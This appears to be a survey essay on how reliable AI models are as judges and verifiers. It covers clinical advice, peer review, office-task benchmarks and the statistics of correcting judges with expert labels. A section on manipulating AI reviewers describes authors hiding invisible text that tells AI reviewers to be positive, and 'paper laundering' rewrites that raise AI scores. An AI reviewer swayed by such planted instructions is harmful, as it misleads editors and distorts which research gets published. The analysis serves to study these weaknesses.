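Bokov and colleagues found that a verifier's accuracy can depend heavily on the criterion. They tuned a verifier to predict the scores, from 0 to 3, that physicians gave to model-written second opinions, and tested it on cases not used in the tuning. Its average error was 0.50 points for the management plan and 0.63 for factual grounding, but 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the final conclusion. For the conclusion, the verifier did worse than always answering 1.5, which could never be wrong by more than 1.5 points. That error includes a penalty for cases where the verifier gave no score, and the sample was small. Still, a hospital that looked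 only at factual grounding would have greatly overestimated this verifier.

Results also vary between tasks. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as judges on five clinical tasks. On some tasks, the best commercial models agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with one another, but no model did so on all five. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and models compared several AI systems' answers to real questions from clinicians. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best, but ranked the others differently. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the specialists' and −1 means the reverse, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.267 and GPT-5.5 averaged −0.200. GPT-5.5 also favoured its own answers.

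Some verifiers are too strict and others too lenient, which makes these differences harder to correct for. A jury of three models in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) was consistently stricter than expert panels, and the researchers had to calibrate it against 300 expert scores.

### Why a validated grader is not yet a check on live advice

Even if the hospital's verifier applied rubrics as well as a physician does, it would still need a rubric for the man with chest pain. Somebody has to decide that the timing of the blood test matters in his case, and in the studies above physicians had done this before the verifier was used. For the Japanese rubrics, the researchers budgeted an hour of physician time per case, even though the rubrics already existed and GPT-5.5 drafted the changes. A doctor could read the man's record in less time.

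The hospital could have a model write the criteria or ask the verifier for an overall verdict. Both may work, but the kappas for physician-written criteria don't apply to either approach. Hisada and colleagues similarly note that tests of their own verifier measure how faithfully it applies the criteria, but not whether it detects unexpected false statements or whether the advice is safe.

Small error rates per criterion also add up. The verifier in the laboratory study gave the right verdict on 94.5% of criteria, and each case had about eight. If errors were independent, about 36% of the responses ($1-0.945^8$) would get at least one wrong verdict. The true share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in difficult cases. These errors hardly matter for comparing models, but a single wrong verdict may decide whether a patient goes home.

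The model that generates the hospital's responses may also differ from the one used in the validation. Zhao and colleagues checked their verifier on responses from one model, and the Japanese physicians graded responses from one commercial model. A newer model could make mistakes that are harder to detect, as Zhou and colleagues found for mathematics and other subjects.

Live cases are often incomplete. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and had four models respond. A good response would point out what was missing, ask for it or avoid a firm conclusion. Four model judges and two independent clinicians rated 50 of the responses. The judges found between 66% and 84% of them to be suitably cautious, while one clinician found only 52% to be so.

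The other clinician accepted 70%, which is closer to the judges' average of 76% than to the first clinician's rate. But the gap between the judges and the clinicians was wider in the 28 cases where caution mattered most, because by Afrasyab's own assessment the deletion had removed clinically important information. In those cases the judges accepted 79% on average, while the clinicians accepted 46% and 68%. The sample is small, and many of the deletions cut a word in half, which makes the missing text unusually easy to notice.

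A common proposal is to use verifiers for routine work and send difficult cases to people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that verifiers pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to human experts. A verifier can only pass on uncertain cases if it recognises its own uncertainty. The physicians in the German study could decline to judge an answer, and did so more often on harder questions. Seven of the nine verifiers had the same option but used it in at most 0.51% of their judgements, and two of the strongest never used it. The models' greater confidence was perhaps justified, since each was trained on text about every speciality. But a hospital couldn't have relied on them to identify uncertain cases, and would have to choose cases for human review in some other way, for instance by sending every patient with chest pain to a doctor.

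The study of surgical patients is the closest of these to a test on live advice, because the conversations were real. The study reasonably limits its conclusion to a clearly defined framework. Extending that conclusion to emergency discharges would require repeating the validation on them.

### Finding out what happened later

Later outcomes can settle some medical questions that experts can't. If a patient has a heart attack the day after going home, that shows he was in danger when he left, without the need for a rubric. Once the outcome is known, a model can often easily compare it with the original proposal. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a verifier that scored diagnoses agreed with a physician on 96.5% of 200 cases. Most disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" should count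 as "pneumonia".

A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad. If 1,000 patients each have a 0.5% chance of a heart attack after discharge, about five will have one, even if sending all of them home was reasonable. To judge a decision fairly, a reviewer should see only what the doctor could have known at the time. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in a benchmark built from the records of 405 patients, assessing each decision only on the evidence available when it was made.

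Outcomes are more informative over many patients, but rare harms take a long time to show up. If 300 discharged patients have no heart attack, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Also, if the hospital admits and treats a patient, nobody learns what would have happened at home. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning similar patients to different methods and comparing the groups.

A Swedish trial tested AI-supported breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system rated the risk in each image and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. The researchers tracked which women were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening, because the earlier screening may have missed those cancers.

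Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, without causing more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

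In this trial, the AI system read images alongside radiologists, and people decided which women to call back. The AI did not check another AI's output, so the trial doesn't show that a second model can replace the expert who does that. It does give an example of convincing evidence for replacing some of the experts' work, since one radiologist with AI did most of the reading that two would otherwise have done.

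The trial also shows a weakness of measuring agreement. If the researchers had treated the two radiologists' verdict as the truth, they would have counted as an error every cancer that only the AI-supported reading could find. A study of agreement can therefore show at most that a verifier is as good as the experts, even if it is better.

Even this evidence is incomplete. The published percentages imply that for every 100 cancers found between screenings in the standard group, about 282 were found at screening. The corresponding figures with AI are 88 and 363. Screening with AI support therefore found about 29% more cancers, but most of the additional ones weren't matched by a fall in cancers between screenings. Some may be cancers that the next screening would have found, and treating them earlier may help. Others may never have harmed the woman, so she was treated without benefit. Longer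 follow-up is needed to tell how many there are of each.

A hospital could test a verifier for chest pain in the same way. With safeguards, it could randomly assign discharge proposals to review by a doctor or by the verifier, then count unnecessary admissions, as well as heart attacks and deaths over the next month. The verifier studies described above compare one set of verdicts with another and don't follow patients.

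### Weighing the risks for one patient

Suppose everyone agrees that the man has a 1.5% chance of a heart attack that the tests have missed. They can still disagree about whether he should go home. Let $p$ be this chance, and let missing a heart attack be $k$ times as bad as an unnecessary stay in hospital. If we ignore everything else, going home is the better choice when

$$p < \frac{1}{1+k}$$

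If $k$ is 100, the threshold is about 1%, and he should stay. If $k$ is 50, it is about 2%, and he should go home. He might look after a wife with dementia who can't be alone overnight, which would make a night in hospital a serious harm for him. Another man with the same test results might live alone and be terrified of dying.

A second model can check the estimate of 1.5% and notice if the first model got the threshold wrong. It could also ask the man what matters to him, and might do this more patiently than a busy doctor. Neither the model nor a doctor can find the value of $k$ from the medical record alone. Outcomes don't reveal it either, because sending him home may have been the right decision for him even if he then has a heart attack.

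A rubric that awards points for cautious advice includes a trade-off that its author made for patients in general. In the laboratory study, for example, one critical error cancelled all the points a response had earned. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it can't reflect how an individual patient weighs an error against everything else.

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* compares what different models recommend in ethically difficult cases, how confident they are and how often they change their answers. It sets no reference answers, so it doesn't assess whether any recommendation was ethically correct. If two models agree in a case like this, the patient learns what models tend to recommend, but he may reasonably want something else.

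### What an accountable clinician adds

A doctor responsible for the discharge can do more than accept or reject the proposal. If something doesn't fit, the doctor can examine the man again, order the second troponin test or keep him for another three hours. The doctor can also depart from the guideline for a reason it doesn't cover, and explain that reason to the man, to colleagues and, if it goes badly, to a court. A model can write an equally good explanation, but it has no medical licence that could be revoked, and the man's family can't hold it responsible.

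Peng and colleagues suggest that models may give in to patients more easily because they don't face the professional and legal consequences that clinicians do. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and two of the 19 models in their study never gave in. Those consequences can also lead doctors to make worse decisions, so they don't guarantee a better one about the man with chest pain. A doctor who fears being sued over a missed heart attack has a reason to admit patients who would be better off at home, and the doctor rarely gets the blame for a needless night in hospital.

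The more dependable benefit of holding a doctor accountable probably comes after the decision. If a patient returns with a heart attack, the doctor has to find out what went wrong, and may learn that the department has been skipping the second blood test. A company that sold insured outcomes, as Catalini and colleagues expect, could also investigate its verifier's failures, but it would need access to patients' later records and a reason to look for harm that nobody has complained about.

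Having an accountable doctor doesn't help if the doctor only signs what the models have already approved. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing the clinicians explanations didn't solve the problem. A doctor who approves hundreds of discharges a day may therefore repeat the models' mistakes and take the blame for them. To benefit from an accountable doctor, the hospital has to give the doctor enough time to see the patient and the authority to keep the patient in the hospital.

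## Peer review and other judgements with no agreed standard

Doctors can often find out later what happened to a patient, but an editor who rejects a research paper usually never learns whether the decision was right. Another journal may publish the paper, and readers may then ignore it or make it famous, but neither outcome settles the question.

Peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, is the best-studied case of a judgement with no agreed standard. Qualified people disagree, and no later event settles who was right. There is no ground truth for the verdict as a whole, so a verifier can't be accurate in the usual sense and can only be measured by how well it agrees with other people's judgements.

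### Why reviewers disagree

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method makes image-recognition models slightly more accurate. Two reviewers could disagree about it in at least three ways:

| Source of disagreement | Example | What more evidence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing truth | Would the gain hold up on other images? | Settle it, if somebody ran the experiment |
| Many acceptable answers | Should the authors add a second dataset or a theoretical analysis? | Show that either would help |
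| Values | Does a small, solid gain deserve the place more than a bold idea that may be wrong? | Make the trade-off clearer, without settling it |

A review score such as 6 out of 10 mixes three kinds of judgement, and a verifier's agreement with the reviewer means something different for each. If the correct answer is unknown, they can agree and both be wrong. If many answers are acceptable, they can disagree without either being wrong, so low agreement isn't a failure. If the dispute is about values, agreement means the verifier's judgements reflect that reviewer's priorities, and a conference would first have to decide whether it wants those priorities.

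Peer reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has twice sent a set of submissions to two separate committees. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), one committee did not accept 49.5% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, kappa is about 0.33. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) cites Cortes and Lawrence's reanalysis of the 2014 experiment, in which they attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjectivity.

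Cortes and Lawrence also found that accepted papers with higher review scores did not get more citations. Citations are a poor measure of quality because they reflect attention, but nobody has a much better one.

### AI reviews against paid human reviews

The most striking result in favour of AI reviewers comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The study used papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. These experts read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of suggestions, so the comparison is more demanding than the usual one with tired volunteers. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

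The collection had 124 papers and 134 human reviews, because ten papers had two reviews each. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. The first time, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no other tools. The second time, it had a prompt written for it and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews.

In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5 compared two reviews of each paper. It first selected which of seven areas applied, such as methods, framing or sources, so that a paper without figures wasn't judged on its figures. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each area, and scored them from 0 to 10. It compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times.

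The AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the comparison, and had the higher average score in every area. It made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. King and Worthington had expected the AI to do better in some areas some of the time.

### The circularity objection

In *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026), the computational biologist Heng Li objects to using one model to judge another's reviews. Li argues that AI models think alike, so affinity bias could lead GPT-5.5 to rate Claude's reviews higher even if they were no better.

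Li cites *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, by Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), for the claim that models reason in similar ways. Their evidence is about AI reviewers rather than AI judges of reviews, but it is relevant. They used AI to generate new reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human ones, with an average similarity of 0.882 compared with 0.811, where 1 means identical. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. A GPT-based reviewer used the phrase "if not, can you comment on" for 13.3% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

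*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows that agreement between models can establish little by itself. Suppose three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions as good enough to accept. Unless the reviewers err independently, human experts might accept all 200 or none of them. If experts then read the 200 and accept 120, any number of the other 800 could still be acceptable, so the AI reviewers might have found every good paper or only 13% of them.

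King and Worthington anticipated much of this objection and ran several checks:

- They took the judge from a different company. This deals with the simplest form of self-preference, but models from different companies also share many errors.
- They had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and separately compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their advantage both times, so neither polished prose nor sheer length explains it.
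- They gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscript, because the main overall ranking used only the two reviews. It still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.
- They checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. This is probably the best of the controls that don't involve human judges, because the manuscript often settles whether a claim about it is right.
- They asked three former editors of leading journals to judge ten randomly chosen pairs. As Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes, the editors didn't know that a model had written one of the reviews, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

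The editors' judgements are the most important evidence because the editors are human. Thirty judgements is a small sample, but a 26 to 4 split is hard to attribute to chance. Li replies that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they couldn't assess a review's depth. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports a similar doubt about whether the editors were experts in the papers' subjects, and a complaint that a model had generated the areas of comparison. Erz nevertheless thinks that models are excellent at reviewing.

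One review might make twelve accurate points about a paper's statistics, while another makes three and adds that specialists stopped trusting the paper's dataset years ago. If nobody published the reason, Claude wouldn't mention the problem in a review, and GPT-5.5 wouldn't notice the omission. An editor from a neighbouring field might also choose the review with twelve points. None of the controls would detect this, because each relies on a judge that is either a model or someone who may lack the specialist's knowledge.

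The controls largely rule out the explanation that GPT-5.5 favoured the AI reviews only because of their prose style. They also make it likely that the AI reviews were more accurate about what the papers contained. But the judge and the reviewer could still be wrong in the same way about what a paper most needs. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether authors who received the AI reviews then wrote better papers, which would have been a more direct test.

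### When people do the judging

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with human judges, which took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference. Each of 22,977 papers received one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, alongside at least two human ones. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. It checked each paper in five stages, ran code to test the mathematics and criticised its own draft review.

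In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews had the biggest advantages in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38) and to contain technical errors of their own (0.22).

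The last figure seems to contradict King and Worthington, who found far fewer incorrect claims in AI reviews. The AAAI reviews were written in 2025 by an older model that sometimes misread equations and tables. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. The AAAI respondents also knew which review was AI-written and may have looked harder for its errors.

Smaller comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite two from 2026. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, and Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. Li describes a third, in which Lemberger and colleagues asked authors for their views. In a fourth, *CMU Paper Reviewer*, expert scientists judged each review point by point.

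| Comparison | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | GPT-5.5 | AI reviews better in nearly every pair |
| King and Worthington | Three former editors, blind | AI reviews better in 26 of 30 judgements |
| Cardiology journal | Two editors, blind | AI reviews better on five of seven criteria |
| AAAI-26 | Authors and committee members, not blind | AI reviews better on six of nine criteria |
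| *CMU Paper Reviewer* | Expert scientists | GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers |
| Lemberger and colleagues | Authors | Human reviews better, except on clarity and politeness |
| *BMJ Open* | Comparison of the points raised | Human reviews more detailed and varied |

The models and prompts differ, so the table can't show who is right, but it does suggest that the choice of judge matters. Li concludes that authors and reviewers, when asked, generally don't say AI reviews are better. The evidence is more mixed than Li suggests, because the AAAI authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

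The lack of an agreed standard also means that every group of human judges has its own bias. Authors may prefer the review that asks for less work, as Li concedes, and committee members who compare AI reviews with human ones are in effect grading their own profession's work.

A review that is useful as optional advice can become a burden when authors must answer every comment, as journals normally require. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper, and expects that authors would rate AI reviews lower if they had to reply to each point. The AAAI authors did not have to reply. According to Li, no study has yet tested AI reviews in a normal cycle of review and revision.

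### Finding errors and judging importance

Some of a reviewer's work is purely a matter of judgement, but some of it is finding errors that can be demonstrated. A wrong sign in an equation is wrong whatever anyone thinks of the paper, and the reviewer can point to it. Researchers can test how well a reviewer finds such errors by planting them in papers and counting how many the reviewer catches.

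Biswas and colleagues tested their system on 783 altered versions of published papers. It found 76% of the errors in correctness and 75% of those in the evaluation of results, but only 45% of those in significance, which concerns how the work relates to earlier research. A single prompt found 61%, 52% and 26% respectively. The stage of the system that checked for errors of significance found 53% of them, so the final review left out some that it had found.

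A model decided whether each review had found the planted error, but this is much less circular than asking a model which review is better, because the researchers know what they planted. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one author checked the same kind of decision made by a panel of models for one astrophysics paper, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited an AI reviewer with finding an error that the author thought the reviewer had missed. This raised the detection rate only from 31.1% to 34.8%. By either count, AI reviewers missed about two thirds of the errors planted in that paper.

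Planted errors can't test whether a reviewer can tell a minor result from a major one, because even the planted errors of significance are false or misleading statements with a known correction. In the AAAI survey's written comments, the most frequent criticism was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* cites a similar finding by Shin and colleagues that AI reviewers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

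"Too much" here means more than human reviewers give, and human reviewers might be wrong. A field that publishes many exciting results that nobody can reproduce might do better with reviewers who cared more about validity. But that would be a change of policy, and the field should make it deliberately, not as a side effect of its choice of model.

Models that review papers also apply some threshold for acceptance, even if nobody has chosen one. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 language-technology conference. The models had the conference's guidelines but no target acceptance rate. Four accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted almost two thirds. The conference accepted less than a quarter of its submissions, but the comparison is fair only if the 137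 papers were typical of them.

An editor could correct for leniency by ranking the papers and taking the top quarter, but correcting the order of the ranking is harder. Verma found that the models strongly favoured values such as caring, tolerance and benevolence, and pointed out that people's preferences during training shape a model's values. Those people were mostly rating answers to ordinary requests, and had no reason to think about what a scientific field should publish.

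Based on King and Worthington's results, Turner thinks AI could do more of the work of improving papers than earlier proposals allowed. But Turner wants an accountable person to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal, because that is a judgement about what a field should read.

### Panels of AI reviewers

Journals and conferences ask several people to review a paper partly because their priorities differ and their mistakes may cancel out. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), Yuxiang Wei, Jonas Mueller and colleagues tested whether panels of models have the same advantage. They used 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025 and up to eight models from different families.

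A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. *Review Arcade* (2026) also found this, though Baumann and colleagues found a much lower correlation of 0.15. Matching another human isn't a very demanding standard, given how little human reviewers agree with each other.

Eight models together, however, were only as good at scoring papers as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Letting the models read one another's reviews made their ratings more alike but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

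The eight reviews combined also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, so a conference that replaced its reviewers with these eight models would lose a large share of the criticism it now gets. This doesn't show that the AI reviews were worse, because the measure doesn't count valid points that only the models raised. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI system's reviews also focused on different aspects of papers than human reviews did.

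Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a paper from the study that a conference had rejected. Nine AI systems each took the role of the senior researcher who reads the reviews and decides whether to accept a paper. All nine recommended accepting this one after reading AI reviews of it, but most agreed with the conference when they read the human reviews. Across all the submissions tested, the nine unanimously contradicted the conference's decision 11.2% of the time with AI reviews and 5.8% with human ones.

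The conference may have been wrong about that paper, since a second committee often reaches a different decision. The comparison also favours the human reviews, because the conference based its decisions on them. The unanimity is more worrying than the verdict, because an editor who saw nine recommendations to accept would reasonably feel confident, even if all nine had followed the same set of similar reviews.

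The human reviews in these comparisons are also becoming less independent of AI. Baumann and colleagues, relying on a detector's labels, classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same ICLR paper have become more alike in content as well as wording, although it couldn't establish how much of this was due to AI. If the trend continues, studies that test AI reviewers against "human" reviews will partly be comparing them with other AI output.

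### Manipulating AI reviewers

Authors want their papers accepted, so reviewers have to resist attempts to influence them. AI reviewers often don't, as Ananya reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026). Some scientists have put invisible text in their papers instructing AI reviewers to be positive. Most conferences forbid this and reject any paper in which they detect it.

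A less obvious way to raise an AI reviewer's score, which breaks no rule, is to have a model rewrite the paper in response to its AI review. Baumann and colleagues tested this with no new experiments and no human supervision. They call it *paper laundering*, and it costs about 25 cents per paper. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewritten papers used more hedging words and more emphatic words, such as "robust". The more substantive changes were mostly interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

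*Review Arcade* tried a prompt based on theirs and found no significant effect, but superficial changes made in other ways raised the overall score of 36% of papers. The size of the effect depends on the set-up, but even a small one could get a borderline paper accepted.

Clearer writing deserves a higher score, and style influences human reviewers too. But a trick that works on one person may fail on the next, while the same rewriting raised scores from several models. Baumann and colleagues argue that human biases partly cancel out across many reviewers, whereas a weakness in a widely used model affects every paper it reviews.

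King and Worthington propose that journals publish an official review prompt. Authors would run it on their own papers, revise, and submit the AI review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. Turner suggests that the editor also get a second AI review from a private prompt, and call in people for hard cases. Authors would find real errors earlier, which is a considerable benefit, but they would also have unlimited attempts to learn which changes improve the AI's review. The private prompt protects the journal only if those changes don't also improve the second review, and they probably will if both prompts use the same model.

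### Disagreement about office work

Experts sometimes disagree even when a standard exists. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests AI agents on office tasks. A model judge and human reviewers check each attempt against a list of things the agent should and should not have done. Two human reviewers working separately disagreed on about one item in ten. Because each attempt involves several items, these disagreements add up, and the two reviewers reached the same overall verdict on only 73.9% of 157 attempts. The model judge matched a given reviewer 81.8% of the time.

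By the usual argument, the judge could now replace the second reviewer. But after the researchers had the two reviewers discuss their differences, the reviewers agreed on every item in 150 of the 157 attempts. Most of their disagreements were therefore probably oversights or different readings of an item, because differences in values would have been harder to resolve by discussion. However, one reviewer may sometimes have given in to the other.

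The judge matched these agreed verdicts on 94.7% of the 150 attempts. All eight of its mistakes were attempts that it passed and the reviewers failed. The true number of mistakes may be higher, because the reviewers had already seen the judge's rulings and may have moved towards them. The first comparison did not show that the judge's errors all went in one direction, because each reviewer's oversights hid the pattern.

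## How much expert labelling it takes to trust a model judge

In the office-work test, the model judge matched the reviewers' agreed verdicts on 94.7% of attempts. In all eight of its mistakes, it passed an attempt the reviewers had failed, so its pass rate was 5.3 percentage points too high, the largest error possible at that level of agreement. If four of the mistakes had been wrong fails instead, agreement would have been the same and the pass rate exactly right. Because an agreement rate doesn't distinguish wrong passes from wrong fails, it is weak support for the fourth premise, that high agreement with experts shows a verifier can replace them.

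*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how a verifier's errors can put two models in the wrong order. If a verifier agrees with the ground truth on a share $r$ of a model's outputs, it can overstate or understate that model's accuracy by as much as $1-r$. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time, and the verifier accepts all its right answers and a third of its wrong ones, for a score of 80%. Model B is right 85% of the time, but the verifier accepts only 75% of its answers, all of them right. The verifier agrees with the truth 90% of the time for both models, yet ranks the worse one first. At 90% agreement, only a gap of more than 20 points in true accuracy guarantees the right order. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing the order across a two-point gap would take agreement above 99%.

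A judge's errors can plausibly favour weaker generators. Suppose several generators answer yes-or-no questions, and all of them are right wherever the judge is right. They can differ only on the questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks right answers as wrong, so it ranks them in exactly the reverse order. When Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to rank the ten leading models, the order changed a great deal. But a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise chose a wrong answer at random, kept the ranking almost intact. An accurate ranking depends more on the judge's errors falling evenly across the generators than on how many errors it makes.

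### Correcting machine verdicts with expert labels

If experts label a small random sample of outputs, anyone can measure the verifier's bias and subtract it. This is the idea of *prediction-powered inference*. The verifier scores a large number $N$ of outputs, and both the verifier and the experts score a further $n$. If $\bar v$ is the share that the verifier passes and $\bar e$ the share that the experts pass, the corrected estimate is

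$$\hat\theta = \bar v_N + (\bar e_n - \bar v_n)$$

Suppose the verifier passes 88% of 10,000 outputs. The verifier and experts both label another 200, of which the verifier passes 86% and the experts pass 80%. The verifier's pass rate is 6 points too high on this sample, so the estimate is that experts would pass 88% − 6% = 82% of the 10,000.

Rewriting the sum as 80% + (88% − 86%) makes the verifier's contribution clearer. The estimate starts from the experts' 80%. The verifier passed 86% of the sample and 88% of the large set, which suggests that the sample was a little harder than average, so the estimate goes up by 2 points. A verifier can therefore be very lenient and still be useful, as long as its pass rate is lower on harder samples. But it only corrects for luck in drawing the sample, which limits how many expert labels it can save.

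### How many labels a verifier saves

The saving depends on the correlation $c$ between the verifier's scores and the experts'. To derive it, give the verifier's adjustment a weight $w$, so that the estimate is $\bar e_n + w(\bar v_N - \bar v_n)$. If $N$ is so large that $\bar v_N$ is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_e^2 - 2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(e,v) + w^2\sigma_v^2\right)$$

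where $\sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of the two sets of scores. This is smallest when $w = \mathrm{Cov}(e,v)/\sigma_v^2$, and it then equals $(1-c^2)\,\sigma_e^2/n$. Without the verifier, the variance would be $\sigma_e^2/n$. So $n$ expert labels with the verifier are worth $n/(1-c^2)$ labels without it, and the saving is a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-c^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better if it uses only the two sets of scores and the samples are random.

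Suppose that in the sample of 200, the experts and the verifier both passed 154 outputs and both failed 22, the verifier alone passed 18, and the experts alone passed 6. They agree on 88% of outputs, $c$ is 0.59, and the saving is a factor of 1.54. (The best weight is about 0.7, which lowers the estimate from 82% to just over 81%.) The table gives the number of expert labels needed to estimate a pass rate near 80%, assuming unlimited machine verdicts:

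| Margin of error (95%) | Experts alone | With this verifier | With a twofold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 246 | 160 | 123 |
| ±2 points | 1,537 | 1,000 | 768 |
| ±1 point | 6,147 | 4,001 | 3,073 |

A verifier's agreement with the ground truth is a poor guide to how much expert labelling it saves. The two verifiers compared in the first section agreed with the ground truth 90.0% and 91.8% of the time, but the first would reduce expert labelling by a factor of 1.85 and the second by a factor of only 1.05. Cohen's kappa is a better guide because it equals $c$ when the verifier and the experts pass the same share of outputs.

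### The twofold limit

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem shows that if a verifier agrees with the ground truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the generator it judges is correct, then $c^2$ is at most 1/2. Such a verifier can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

Suppose a generator gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right. A verifier with at most 90% agreement makes at least 100 mistakes, which equals the number of wrong outputs. The verifier is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong outputs and its mistakes are 100 right outputs that it also rejects. Then $c^2$ is 0.44 and the saving is a factor of 1.8.

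The shorter of the two proofs replaces each verdict with the probability $p$ that an output with that verdict is right. In the example, $p$ is 1 for an accepted output and 1/2 for a rejected one.

1. The average of $p(1-p)$, written $M$, is the variance that the verdicts leave unexplained. If the generator's accuracy is $b$, the total variance is $b(1-b)$, so $c^2 = 1 - M/(b(1-b))$.
2. A verifier that accepted each output at random with probability $p$ would be wrong with probability $2M$. Dorner and colleagues show that if the original verifier is wrong at least as often as the generator, so is this randomised one, which means that $2M \ge 1-b$.
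3. Putting the two together gives $c^2 \le 1 - 1/(2b)$. This is at most 1/2, because $b$ can't exceed 1.

The saving is therefore at most a factor of $2b$, or 1.6 for a generator that is right 80% of the time. A verifier that makes fewer mistakes than the generator can save more, up to a factor of 4 with half as many mistakes and 20 with a tenth as many.

In their experiments, which used models from 2023 and 2024, the possible saving mostly stayed below the twofold limit. On MMLU, it exceeded twofold only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it came close to twofold for some chatbots but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but didn't raise the saving above the limit when the judge was weaker than the generator. Current models would give different figures, but the theorem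 applies to any judge that meets its conditions, including crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

Larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than producing, for instance when the judge has a reference answer. On the questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, a human-written reference raised its kappa from 0.16 to 0.81. If we treat those kappas as correlations, the saving in expert labels rises from 3% to almost two-thirds. Savings can also be large when a strong model judges a weak one, which is common because many companies use small models to save money. But people most want to avoid expert labelling when a new model may be better than every available judge, and in that case they still need at least half as many labels as they would without a judge.

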